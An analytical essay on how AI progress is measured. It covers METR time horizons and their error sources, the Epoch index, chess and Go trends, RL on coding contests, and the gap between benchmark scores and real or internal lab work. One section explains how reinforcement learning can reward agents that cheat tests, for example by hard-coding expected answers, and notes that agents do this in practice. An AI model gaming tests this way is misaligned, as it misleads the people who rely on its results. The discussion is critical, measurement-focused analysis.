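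Claude Opus 4.6 had almost reached that stage. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set with an estimated human time of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR gets these intervals by repeating its calculation on many random redraws of the tasks and runs. The two ends of the interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than ten months of progress even at the fastest pace in the table.

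Before METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, it had put the same model at about 14 and a half hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed that number to eight or twenty hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January tasks.

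Adding more long tasks can narrow the uncertainty in these estimates. In January, METR increased its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed only five of those 31 tasks while being timed, and the times for the rest are estimates.

Two models can have wide intervals and still be distinguishable. The intervals reflect how much a horizon might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of that error is shared by models tested on the same tasks. If the tasks happen to be easy for their length, for example, both horizons come out too high. The ranking of Opus 4.6 above Opus 4.5 is therefore more certain than their overlapping intervals suggest, but the size of the gap between them is much less certain.

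Timing people on longer tasks would be the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and four cost at least $32,000. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs to take part.

Cotra, who works at METR, raises a more basic problem, which is that very long projects may be mostly bundles of shorter tasks. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the last, but a team can write down how the parts of a month-long software project fit together and then build them separately. This may even go better than leaving it all to one person. An agent that reliably completes two-week tasks might therefore be able to handle much larger projects with good enough record-keeping. Cotra doubts that this would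 fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need, so that a task wouldn't count as hard just because it is big.

### Errors in the human times

METR fits its curve as if the human time for each task were known exactly, but that time may come from two or three successful attempts, or from a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis accounting for this uncertainty. The results were reassuring about the trend but much less so about the time horizons themselves.

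The intervals for the horizons grew by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who fail at a task would mostly have needed longer than those who succeed. That would raise a 12-hour horizon to about 15 to 18 hours. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be 5 hours or 28. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

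The trend holds up so well because multiplying every human time by the same number shifts the whole line on the chart without changing its slope. If METR's human times were all half as long as they should be, horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours would become 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and they would still double just as often.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Suppose METR's measured times are right for one-hour tasks, but a task it lists at 16 hours would take an ordinary programmer 32, because stronger programmers tended to attempt the harder tasks. Progress from one-hour tasks to those listed at 16 hours would then be five doublings instead of four, and the true doubling time would be a fifth shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler says this possible bias cannot be tested with the available data, and has asked METR for the data needed to test it.

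The same worry applies even more to the November tasks. Experts may well judge a two-hour job more accurately than a two-week one. If they overestimate only the long tasks, progress will look faster than it is, whereas overestimating every task by 50% would not distort the trend. Recent models fail mostly on the long tasks, so the recent end of the trend depends heavily on experts' estimates for those tasks.

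### When extra minutes add no difficulty

METR's formula assumes that multiplying the time a task takes a person by ten always adds the same amount to its difficulty for AI. This assumption could be wrong even if the times were measured perfectly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested it on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, the same for all systems, and fitted its shape to the data, requiring only that difficulty never fall as human time rises.

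The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, as METR assumes, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the AI systems than a 2-minute one. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, but it needed a much bigger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten. Lee describes GPT-5's tasks as 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2's, but they are 5,400 times longer, which doesn't make them harder by the same factor.

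Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve by fitting it to four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. The new curve had lower average error than METR's approach on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models the curves are nearly the same, so the finding hardly affects the horizons of 2026.

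It does not undo the exponential trend either. The curve fits do not use release dates, so the method does not force the horizons onto a straight line when METR plots them on a logarithmic scale against time. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge that result.

Their model also gives each AI system an ability score, the α of the formula, that does not depend on converting difficulty into minutes. Oddly, when they rescaled these scores to fit on METR's chart, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. The agreement was closer than for their own corrected horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a very good record of growing ability whose labels in minutes are wrong in places.

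That matters most for forecasts. The longest tasks in the January set take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relation between time and difficulty to stay straight beyond that. If Cotra is right that very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, the curve could flatten again, and horizons might jump from weeks to months with little gain in ability. The curve could also steepen if long projects demand a skill that short ones don't test.

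### An index without hours

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, measures progress without timing people. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from overlapping scores, as statisticians do to link different school exams. It can use results from many existing benchmarks in many subjects, and nobody has to pay a programmer to spend 160 hours on a task. It can also cover models that METR has not yet tested, which in the spring of 2026 included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to METR's own list.

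The drawback is that a score on the index doesn't correspond to anything outside it. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores in November 2026, but neither met the standard for an employee when Hong (2026) tried them on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Nobody could have determined this from their index scores, because no point on the scale represents that standard. Like an Elo rating, the index has an arbitrary zero, so a score twice as high wouldn't mean twice the capability.

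Whether progress looks steady or exponential can depend on the choice between these two scales. In METR's formula the horizon is 2^(α/β), so if ability α rises by the same amount every year and β stays constant, the horizon multiplies by the same factor every year. The same progress is then steady growth in ability and, when we convert ability into human hours, exponential growth in task length. The near-perfect match that Nguyen and Fithian found suggests that this is roughly what METR's chart shows.

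The conversion is useful only where there are tasks to check it against. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticizes forecasters who infer METR-style horizons from the Epoch index, and cites a conversion of this kind that puts the leading 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. The 80% horizon is normally several times shorter than the 50% one, so a model that succeeds on 80% of 27-hour tasks would have a 50% horizon of 100 hours or more, over three times the length of the longest task in the January set. The index can show that such a model is better than its predecessors, but the number of hours comes from assuming that a line stays straight in a range nobody had yet tested.

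## Why progress in games may not predict progress in software

Records of chess programs go back more than sixty years, while no measure of AI programming skill goes back much more than ten. The longer record makes games an appealing, though possibly unreliable, guide to how progress on a hard problem unfolds.

### Chess

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs by playing them against one another, and its top program's rating rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 3,573 in 2020, a gain of 54 points a year. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* estimates that programs took about 49 years, until 2006, to go from the level of a human beginner to a rating above the best human's. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion,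 Garry Kasparov, in a match nine years earlier.

Chess programs improved mostly smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten years of earlier progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years. The top rating rose by 303 points that year and then by only 3 over the next five years. Grace points out that the Association had switched to faster computers just as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program gained about 120 points with the switch, so the new hardware probably explains less than half of the jump.

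Steady gains in chess ratings took exponential growth in computing power. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, and the number of positions multiplies with each additional move. If each player always has ten options, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means examining a million. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points.

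Hardware's share of the progress is harder to estimate. In the data of Thompson and colleagues, computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in chess ratings, while Grace's noisier estimates put hardware's share at about half. The 88% probably overstates hardware's contribution, because methods improved over the same years and the correlation can include their effect. Matches between old and new programs separate the two effects better. *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, a leading program, on good home computers of each year, and attributes 30–50% of the gain to hardware and the rest to methods. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that a modern program would play at Kasparov's level on a 486, an ordinary home computer of the mid-1990s, whereas Deep Blue used 480 specialized processors.

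There may be no single correct figure for how much of the progress in chess programs came from better methods rather than faster hardware. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* describes two ways to measure it. One test measures how little computing power a new program needs to beat an old one on old hardware, and the other measures how much the old program needs to compete with the new one on new hardware. The first might show a 100-fold gain from methods and the second a 10,000-fold gain, because programmers design each program for the machines of its time.

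### Go

Progress was less steady in Go, which has about 130,000 possible positions after one move by each player, compared with 400 in chess. Grace estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, a stone being an extra piece that the weaker player gets at the start. She again attributed about half of the improvement to hardware. But in the Ing Challenge, a contest against strong young players, the handicap programs needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year and, in another period, did not change for three years.

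Faster processors hardly helped Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Chess programs could use the extra speed to look further ahead, but Go programs could not make good use of it. In 2006 programmers adopted a search method that judges a position by playing many quick games from it to the end, and extra computing power began to help again. They started adding neural networks in late 2014.

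DeepMind's AlphaGo then beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in March 2016. Just before the second match, Brundage (2016) argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that hardware explained much of the apparent leap. AlphaGo's rating ranged from about 2,200, an amateur level, to well over 3,000, a professional one, depending on its hardware. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program. On a single machine with one graphics chip, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while many rivals had one or two. Methods still mattered, because AlphaGo's neural networks outplayed all earlier programs even without searching ahead.

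*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes the opposite view from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He argues that AlphaGo contained very little innovation relative to earlier AI, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Whether AlphaGo broke the trend depends on which trend he means. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend at the time and predicted superhuman Go within four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Progress then slowed, so extending the trend in 2014 would probably have given a later date. Neither forecast would have accounted for a large company suddenly putting far more people and hardware into the problem.

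Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to 2017, more than 30 years after programs passed human beginners. That October, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, without the expert human moves that the original AlphaGo had first learned from (World Economic Forum, *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go*, 2017). It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player in May. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 363 points. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs gained an average of 84 points a year over the long run, so the lead equals more than four years of progress at that rate. However, games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate such leads.

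### Atari

On Atari 2600 video games, AI went through the human range much faster. Brundage found that AI was roughly level with people only around 2014 and 2015. By March 2016, the median score across games was well above 100% of the human score and the mean was about 600%, which implies that very high scores on some games pulled up the mean. AI systems were still worse than people at a few games in 2017.

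AI took about 49 years to cross the range of human ability in chess, more than 30 in Go, and perhaps two in Atari games, where it was not compared with the world's best players. Predicting any one of these times from another would have given a badly wrong answer, which is one reason not to expect games to predict the pace of progress in software.

### The argument against predicting from games

A deeper objection is that games have features that make progress unusually easy, and plain-language requests for software lack most of them.

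First, the rules of a game are complete. The rules of chess cover every possible position, while the small-firm owner's request to "email customers whose payment is late" leaves even "late" undefined.

A computer can also simulate a game perfectly, using very little computing power. It can run a reminder program just as easily, but it can't perfectly simulate the customers, banks and mail servers the program will deal with. Finding out how customers react to a third reminder takes weeks and may drive some of them away.

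Games also have an unambiguous score. A game of Go ends with a winner, but two bookkeepers may disagree about whether an email is too rude to send.

A game-playing system can practice against itself, called self-play, for as long as its developers can pay for it, and its opponent improves as it does. A programming system has no opponent, so its developers have to find or create new problems for it.

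Games like chess and Go also require almost no outside knowledge. Eckersley and Nasser noted in their 2017 tracker that a system can play them without knowing anything about people or physics. Writing the reminder program, by contrast, requires some knowledge of bookkeeping and privacy law.

Finally, skill at one game transferred poorly to other tasks. Eckersley and Nasser listed transfer as an open problem even between simple arcade games. As Brundage put it, researchers had found general approaches for building narrow systems, not general ones. The method used to learn Go could also be used to learn other tasks, but mastering Go did not make a system better at them.

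These premises described games and software well in 2017. But they support the conclusion only if progress in software depends on the features that software lacks, and the argument does not establish that.

### The ladder of games

Eckersley and Nasser also made the case for treating games as a guide to AI in general. They imagined a "ladder of games" that runs from simple arcade and strategy games to ones that demand sophisticated language, vision, reasoning and knowledge of the world. They thought games could in principle capture all of intelligence, and that some existing or future game might be AI-complete. In 2017, learning systems were on the first few rungs.

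This is a good reply to anyone who thinks games are too simple to be informative. A game about running the small firm, with invoices, angry customers and a privacy regulator, could require most of the owner's skills to win. But more realistic games lose the features that made progress on simpler ones fast. The simulated customers would have to react as real ones do, which nobody knows how to program exactly, and the score would have to reflect whether the emails were polite. A game that required every skill the reminder program requires would probably be about as hard to learn from as the real job.

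### Learning from programs that pass their tests

Some programming tasks resemble games. A contest problem has a precise statement, and an automatic checker can run a program on hidden tests within seconds. Developers can use such checkers to train language models by reinforcement learning, and since 2024 this has brought large gains in coding and mathematics.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describe how this worked for a small model at the chip company Nvidia:

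1. The model receives 64 problems and writes 16 solutions to each, reasoning in text before it writes the code.
2. A computer compiles and runs all 1,024 programs. Each gets a reward of 1 if it earns full credit and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training algorithm compares attempts at the same problem. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so successes are 0.75 above average and failures 0.25 below.
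4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that text like that of the successful attempts, including the reasoning, becomes more likely, and text like that of the failures less likely.

If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all 16 fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem gets at least one success in 16 attempts only 15% of the time. If its chance is 0.1%, that falls to under 2%. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on problems that a model can already solve sometimes. Self-play in Go avoids this difficulty because a system playing an equally strong copy of itself wins about half its games at any level of skill.

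OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reported strong results for models tested on the contest site Codeforces. Codeforces ratings work much like Elo ratings, and AlphaCode had an estimated rating of 1238 in 2022.

| Model | Codeforces rating | Share of competitors it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11% |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62% |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
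| o1-ioi, with a hand-designed contest strategy | 2214 | 98% |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8% |

Unlike GPT-4o, the other models learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. OpenAI's o3 is rated 1,916 points higher than GPT-4o, a gain that took less than a year. The best chess program took 36 years to gain about as much. The comparison is rough because the two scales rate different players, but it shows that the pace of progress in chess would have been little help in forecasting progress in coding.

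Part of o3's gain came from habits it learned in training. OpenAI's engineers had designed a procedure like AlphaCode's to choose which of thousands of programs o1-ioi would submit, but they gave o3 no such procedure. On some problems, o3 wrote both a fast program and a simple, slow one, then compared their answers on small inputs to catch mistakes. On the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points and o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. Both were limited to 50 submissions per problem.

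Reinforcement learning did much less in Nvidia's experiment. On the 2025 IOI problems, the small model initially scored 130 out of 600. It reached 280 after learning to imitate 1.2 million worked solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 291 after reinforcement learning. Without the imitation stage, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the score only to about 149. The run after imitation was also short, and Ficek and colleagues chose the version from step 39. The stronger model had probably been through far more reinforcement learning, and if so, imitation passed on some of the benefit.

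Feedback during the contest helped more than either kind of training. When the small model could submit ten programs, see its scores on the parts of each problem and try again, for five rounds, it reached 468 points. Ficek and colleagues then ran a larger model on the 2026 IOI problems before their public release, with the same time limits, submission limits and internet restrictions as the contestants. It scored 535.4, and the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it.

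AI has made similar progress in mathematics, where a checker can compare a final answer with the known one. OpenAI found that more reinforcement learning raised o1's scores on competition problems. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get full marks, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

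### Being a game or having feedback

Contest problems have complete rules, a clear score and an easy way to test an attempt. They don't allow self-play in the way Go does, and they require some knowledge of language and algorithms, but progress was still very fast. Language models had already learned much of that knowledge from text, and two decades of old contest problems partly substituted for self-play. Self-play and a low need for outside knowledge were therefore less essential to fast progress than the argument against prediction implies.

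Go supports the same conclusion. It was as much a game in 2003 as in 2016, but years of faster processors did little to improve Go programs. Computing power began to help again when programs could get useful feedback on any position by playing the game out from there.

The type of feedback seems to matter too. The IOI gives separate scores for parts of a problem, whereas the International Collegiate Programming Contest reports only whether a whole program passes. Over five rounds of feedback, Nvidia's larger general model raised its score on the 2025 IOI problems from 344 to 502 points, but the number of collegiate problems it solved rose only from 9.0 to 9.6 out of 12. Ficek and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail verdicts contain too little information to guide further attempts. The remaining collegiate problems may also simply have been harder.

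Whether a task gave fast, reliable feedback therefore predicted progress better than whether it was a game. It predicted which parts of programming would improve quickly, though not how quickly. For the owner's reminder program, a checker can test the date arithmetic and the handling of duplicates, so training can improve those skills much as it improves play in a game. Training can't do the same for working out what the owner means by "late" until somebody has decided what the right answer is.

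Good checkers are also scarcer than the number of programming problems suggests. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 contest problems with tests, but only 3,219 were left for reinforcement learning after they removed problems whose tests were unreliable or too slow. Contest problems are among the easiest programming tasks to check, so the share with usable tests is probably much lower for ordinary software.

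Some evidence suggests that the skills carry over to less game-like work. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of bugs from real projects, OpenAI reported a gain of 8.1 points from GPT-4o to o1-preview, another 8.6 to o1 and another 22.8 to o3. This evidence against poor transfer is limited because these are general models whose training presumably covered much more than contests, and because SWE-bench tasks also have automatic checkers.

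### Passing the tests without doing the job

A checkmate wins a chess game however strange it looks, but a program can pass its tests and still be useless. If the tests for the reminder program check only that no customer gets two emails, a program that sends none will pass. If the tests use the same five invoices every time, a program can pass by storing the five expected answers, without checking any dates.

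Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it rewards any code that passes the tests. Suppose a model solves a hard problem honestly in 1% of attempts and cheats the tests in 5%. Both kinds of attempt get a reward of 1, so five out of six rewarded attempts are cheats, and training mostly teaches the model to cheat. If the developers add tests that catch 90% of the cheats, a third of the rewarded attempts are still cheats, and these are the ones the tests are worst at detecting. Agents do cheat in practice, which is why METR has people review suspicious runs before it calculates time horizons.

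The pass rate would rise in both cases, and nobody could tell from the number alone how much of the rise reflected real improvement. Grace warned in 2013 that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when developers use the measurements to guide their work. Her example was speech recognition, where accuracy in one setting is easier to measure than the range of settings in which a system works well. She expected progress on well-defined measures to overstate the progress people care about.

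Better tests can close many of these gaps, and models can write some of them, as o3 did when it compared a fast program with a slow one. That comparison catches coding errors, but not a misunderstanding of the task that is built into both programs. If a model takes "late" to mean thirty days after the invoice date, but the firm counts from delivery, both programs will produce the same wrong list of customers to email.

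## Whether the trend holds for loosely specified real work

METR's tasks come with full instructions and an automatic checker. Most paid work is more like the small-firm owner's request for reminder emails, which comes with neither. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople repeatedly posting the time-horizon chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. That conclusion follows only if agents can also handle loosely specified work.

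Agents might be worse at loosely specified work but improve at it just as fast. If they can handle messy tasks only a tenth as long as clean ones, and both lengths double every 3.6 months, their performance on messy tasks would lag about a year behind. Slower improvement would matter far more, because the gap would keep widening. If the length for messy tasks doubled only every 7.2 months, it would grow tenfold in two years, while the length for clean tasks would grow a hundredfold.

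### Scoring tasks for messiness

A messy task has unclear goals, missing context, or a result that no automatic checker can judge. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR checked each of its tasks for 16 such features and gave it one point for each feature it had. The features include mistakes that can't be undone, an environment that changes while the agent works, and needed information that the agent has to find.

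The average task scored about 3 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of similar length, each extra point lowered the agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points. But success rates had risen at about the same pace in the messier half of the tasks as in the cleaner half.

This is decent evidence that agents do worse on slightly messy tasks but aren't improving more slowly on them. It is weak evidence about very messy tasks. If each extra messiness point kept lowering the success rate by 8 percentage points, an agent that succeeds half the time on a task with 3 messiness points would have a success rate of −22% on one with 12, which is impossible.

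METR's tasks leave out some of the mess of real work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) pointed out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. None of the tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person. METR therefore sees no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need a manager's usual feedback. This is a large omission for the reminder program, because much of the work is asking the owner what she means by "late".

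### When people judge the code

METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when tests do. In a 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged that none of it could be added to the projects without changes. Common faults were missing tests, missing documentation and poor formatting. METR estimated that fixing the code that passed would take 26 minutes per task on average, about a third of the time people had needed to do the tasks from scratch. The agent could therefore still have saved the maintainers a good deal of work.

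In METR's 2026 study *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and said whether they would merge each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. METR used this figure to correct for strict or inconsistent reviewing, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

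Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. The agents had only one attempt, though, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the code. Many of the rejected changes might have been accepted after a little feedback and revision.

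The maintainers' scores also rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. METR treats this result as only suggestive, and it would be weak evidence of a slower growth rate even if it were exact. If maintainers always accepted half of the changes that pass, a rise in the pass rate from 20% to 80% would raise the acceptance rate from 10% to 40%. The acceptance rate would gain 30 points instead of 60, but both rates would quadruple.

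People can also turn their judgment into a checker by writing it down, as the maintainers behind FrontierCode did. This helps with recurring objections, such as poor style, but the maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, far longer than most clients would spend describing what they want.

### Other kinds of work

Work outside METR's tasks can differ in domain as well as messiness. In a 2025 comparison across several domains, METR found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons for using a computer through its screen, with a mouse and keyboard, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images, but they were growing about as fast as the others. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

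Screen-use benchmarks also have automatic checkers, so a gap of 40 to 100 times can appear even when tasks are clearly specified. It's easy to blame a task's messiness for a failure caused by one weak skill.

Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for some kinds of work. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. If price roughly tracks the hours a job takes, as it should, then longer jobs on that benchmark weren't reliably harder for the model, and a time horizon would mean very little there.

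Mertens and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested models on more than 3,000 text-based tasks drawn from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. Workers in those occupations made over 17,000 judgments of the results. For tasks that take a person three to four hours, the models' estimated success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

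In 2024, METR's 50% horizon for GPT-4o was under ten minutes, while Mertens and colleagues found that models of that period succeeded half the time on tasks of three hours or more. This is almost the reverse of what a critic of METR's chart would expect. Much of the difference is probably due to the standard for success, since workers only had to find the result minimally sufficient. Growth was slower, however, with the odds of success rising from even to about 1.9 to 1 in five quarters, a doubling time of around 17 months.

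### Tasks that require judgment

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added a few tasks with no checkable answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The models had still improved. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That rating evidently does not mean that the designs were ready to use. Nor can a doubling time be calculated from these ratings, because they rank the models without measuring how much better one is than another.

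METR's results show that AI performs at a lower level on work that nobody can easily verify, with some progress over a year on a handful of tasks. They don't establish Faisal's conclusion that AI is improving "far slower" at such work. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that these tasks are much harder to study "and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. Progress on them could be exponential without anybody being able to detect it.

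### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

The best evidence on loosely specified work may come from people who use agents for their own jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports how often coding agents completed the tasks that the company's researchers gave them. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

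The rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing serving code, which runs a trained model for its users. Vague goals are unlikely to fully explain the lower rate, since a program can measure whether serving code is fast and gives the right output. Such code may also be hard to write.

Nobody at OpenAI sat down and marked all these tasks. In September, an earlier *Research acceleration* post from OpenAI had described how it measured success:

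1. An AI agent examines a researcher's session with a coding agent and classifies the outcome as a success, a failure or uncertain.
2. OpenAI excludes the uncertain cases.
3. It groups the remaining tasks by the estimated time a person would need.

Step 2 probably removes many of the messiest tasks. An agent that fixes a crash leaves clear evidence of success, but one that suggests a research direction may not, so Step 2 is more likely to exclude its session. Excluding sessions can also make the reported success rate too high or too low. If 40 of 100 sessions succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

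The success rate also depends on whether tasks completed with human help count. In the September data, a human intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November figures count only unaided successes, so they understate how often a researcher who was willing to step in got the task completed.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so better models and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed to the rise since March. Suppose researchers gave agents only monitoring and serving code, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25% respectively. If monitoring's share grew from zero to 39%, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% with no improvement in the agents.

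Something like this may have happened on a smaller scale. In its September post, OpenAI listed monitoring among the categories where agent use had grown most since January. But it also said that researchers were delegating more high-level work, which should lower the success rate. Researchers give harder work to agents they trust more, so an agent can improve while its success rate stays flat. The published figures don't show which effect was stronger.

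The Rundown AI also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This is the share of all work that the model mostly does, under human supervision, so it rises when researchers delegate more. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

### Two horizons from the same four numbers

Converting OpenAI's success rates into time horizons makes them easier to compare with METR's. We can fit METR's curve of success against task length using only two bands, if we treat tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and those of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long.

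| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon on OpenAI's internal work in October 2026 was about an eighteenth of the working week METR's update gives for GPT-6 Astra. That is almost the same as METR's original figure for GPT-5, from August 2025. By this rough measure, agents did about as well on OpenAI's work as the best agents had done on METR's tasks 14 months earlier.

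How fast the horizon grows depends on the success rate we choose. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than the seven months METR first reported in 2025. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because success rose proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length. A flatter curve reaches 80% only at much shorter tasks.

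The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data, because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either band. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, nearly double the March figure.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam uses the 80% horizon to argue that the most influential AI forecasts are badly wrong. For each company's models, he estimates a METR-style horizon from their scores on the Epoch index and compares it with the horizon implied by the company's internal data. The benchmark-based horizon is 33 times the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Faisal gives the internal horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which implies benchmark-based horizons of roughly nine and six hours.

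Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, but these use a benchmark estimate for the leading model on 1 September. The lower ratios are fairer because they compare each company's data with benchmark scores for the same model.

He attributes the gap to how benchmark tasks are selected. A program must be able to mark them as passed or failed, so they leave out the messiness of real work, even in computer science. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do less well on tasks its employees assign than on the more verifiable tasks in METR's original set.

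Naam considers three objections. One is that the Epoch index may not be the right measure, because converting its scores into hours means extrapolating beyond the tasks that have been tested. His comparison with the *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, avoids this problem and gives even larger ratios, of 111 and 114, but it tests a forecast instead of a measurement. METR's own results are better evidence against the objection. A 50% horizon of a 40-hour working week implies an 80% horizon of about seven to ten hours, at METR's usual ratio between the two. This is close to the benchmark-based figure for OpenAI, so the index probably did not create the gap.

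Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam says he uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't released any that is comparably detailed, and he criticizes it for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from a report on its research. His complaint about openness is reasonable. Even if Anthropic is far ahead, that would not explain why OpenAI's models do so much better on benchmarks than on OpenAI's own work.

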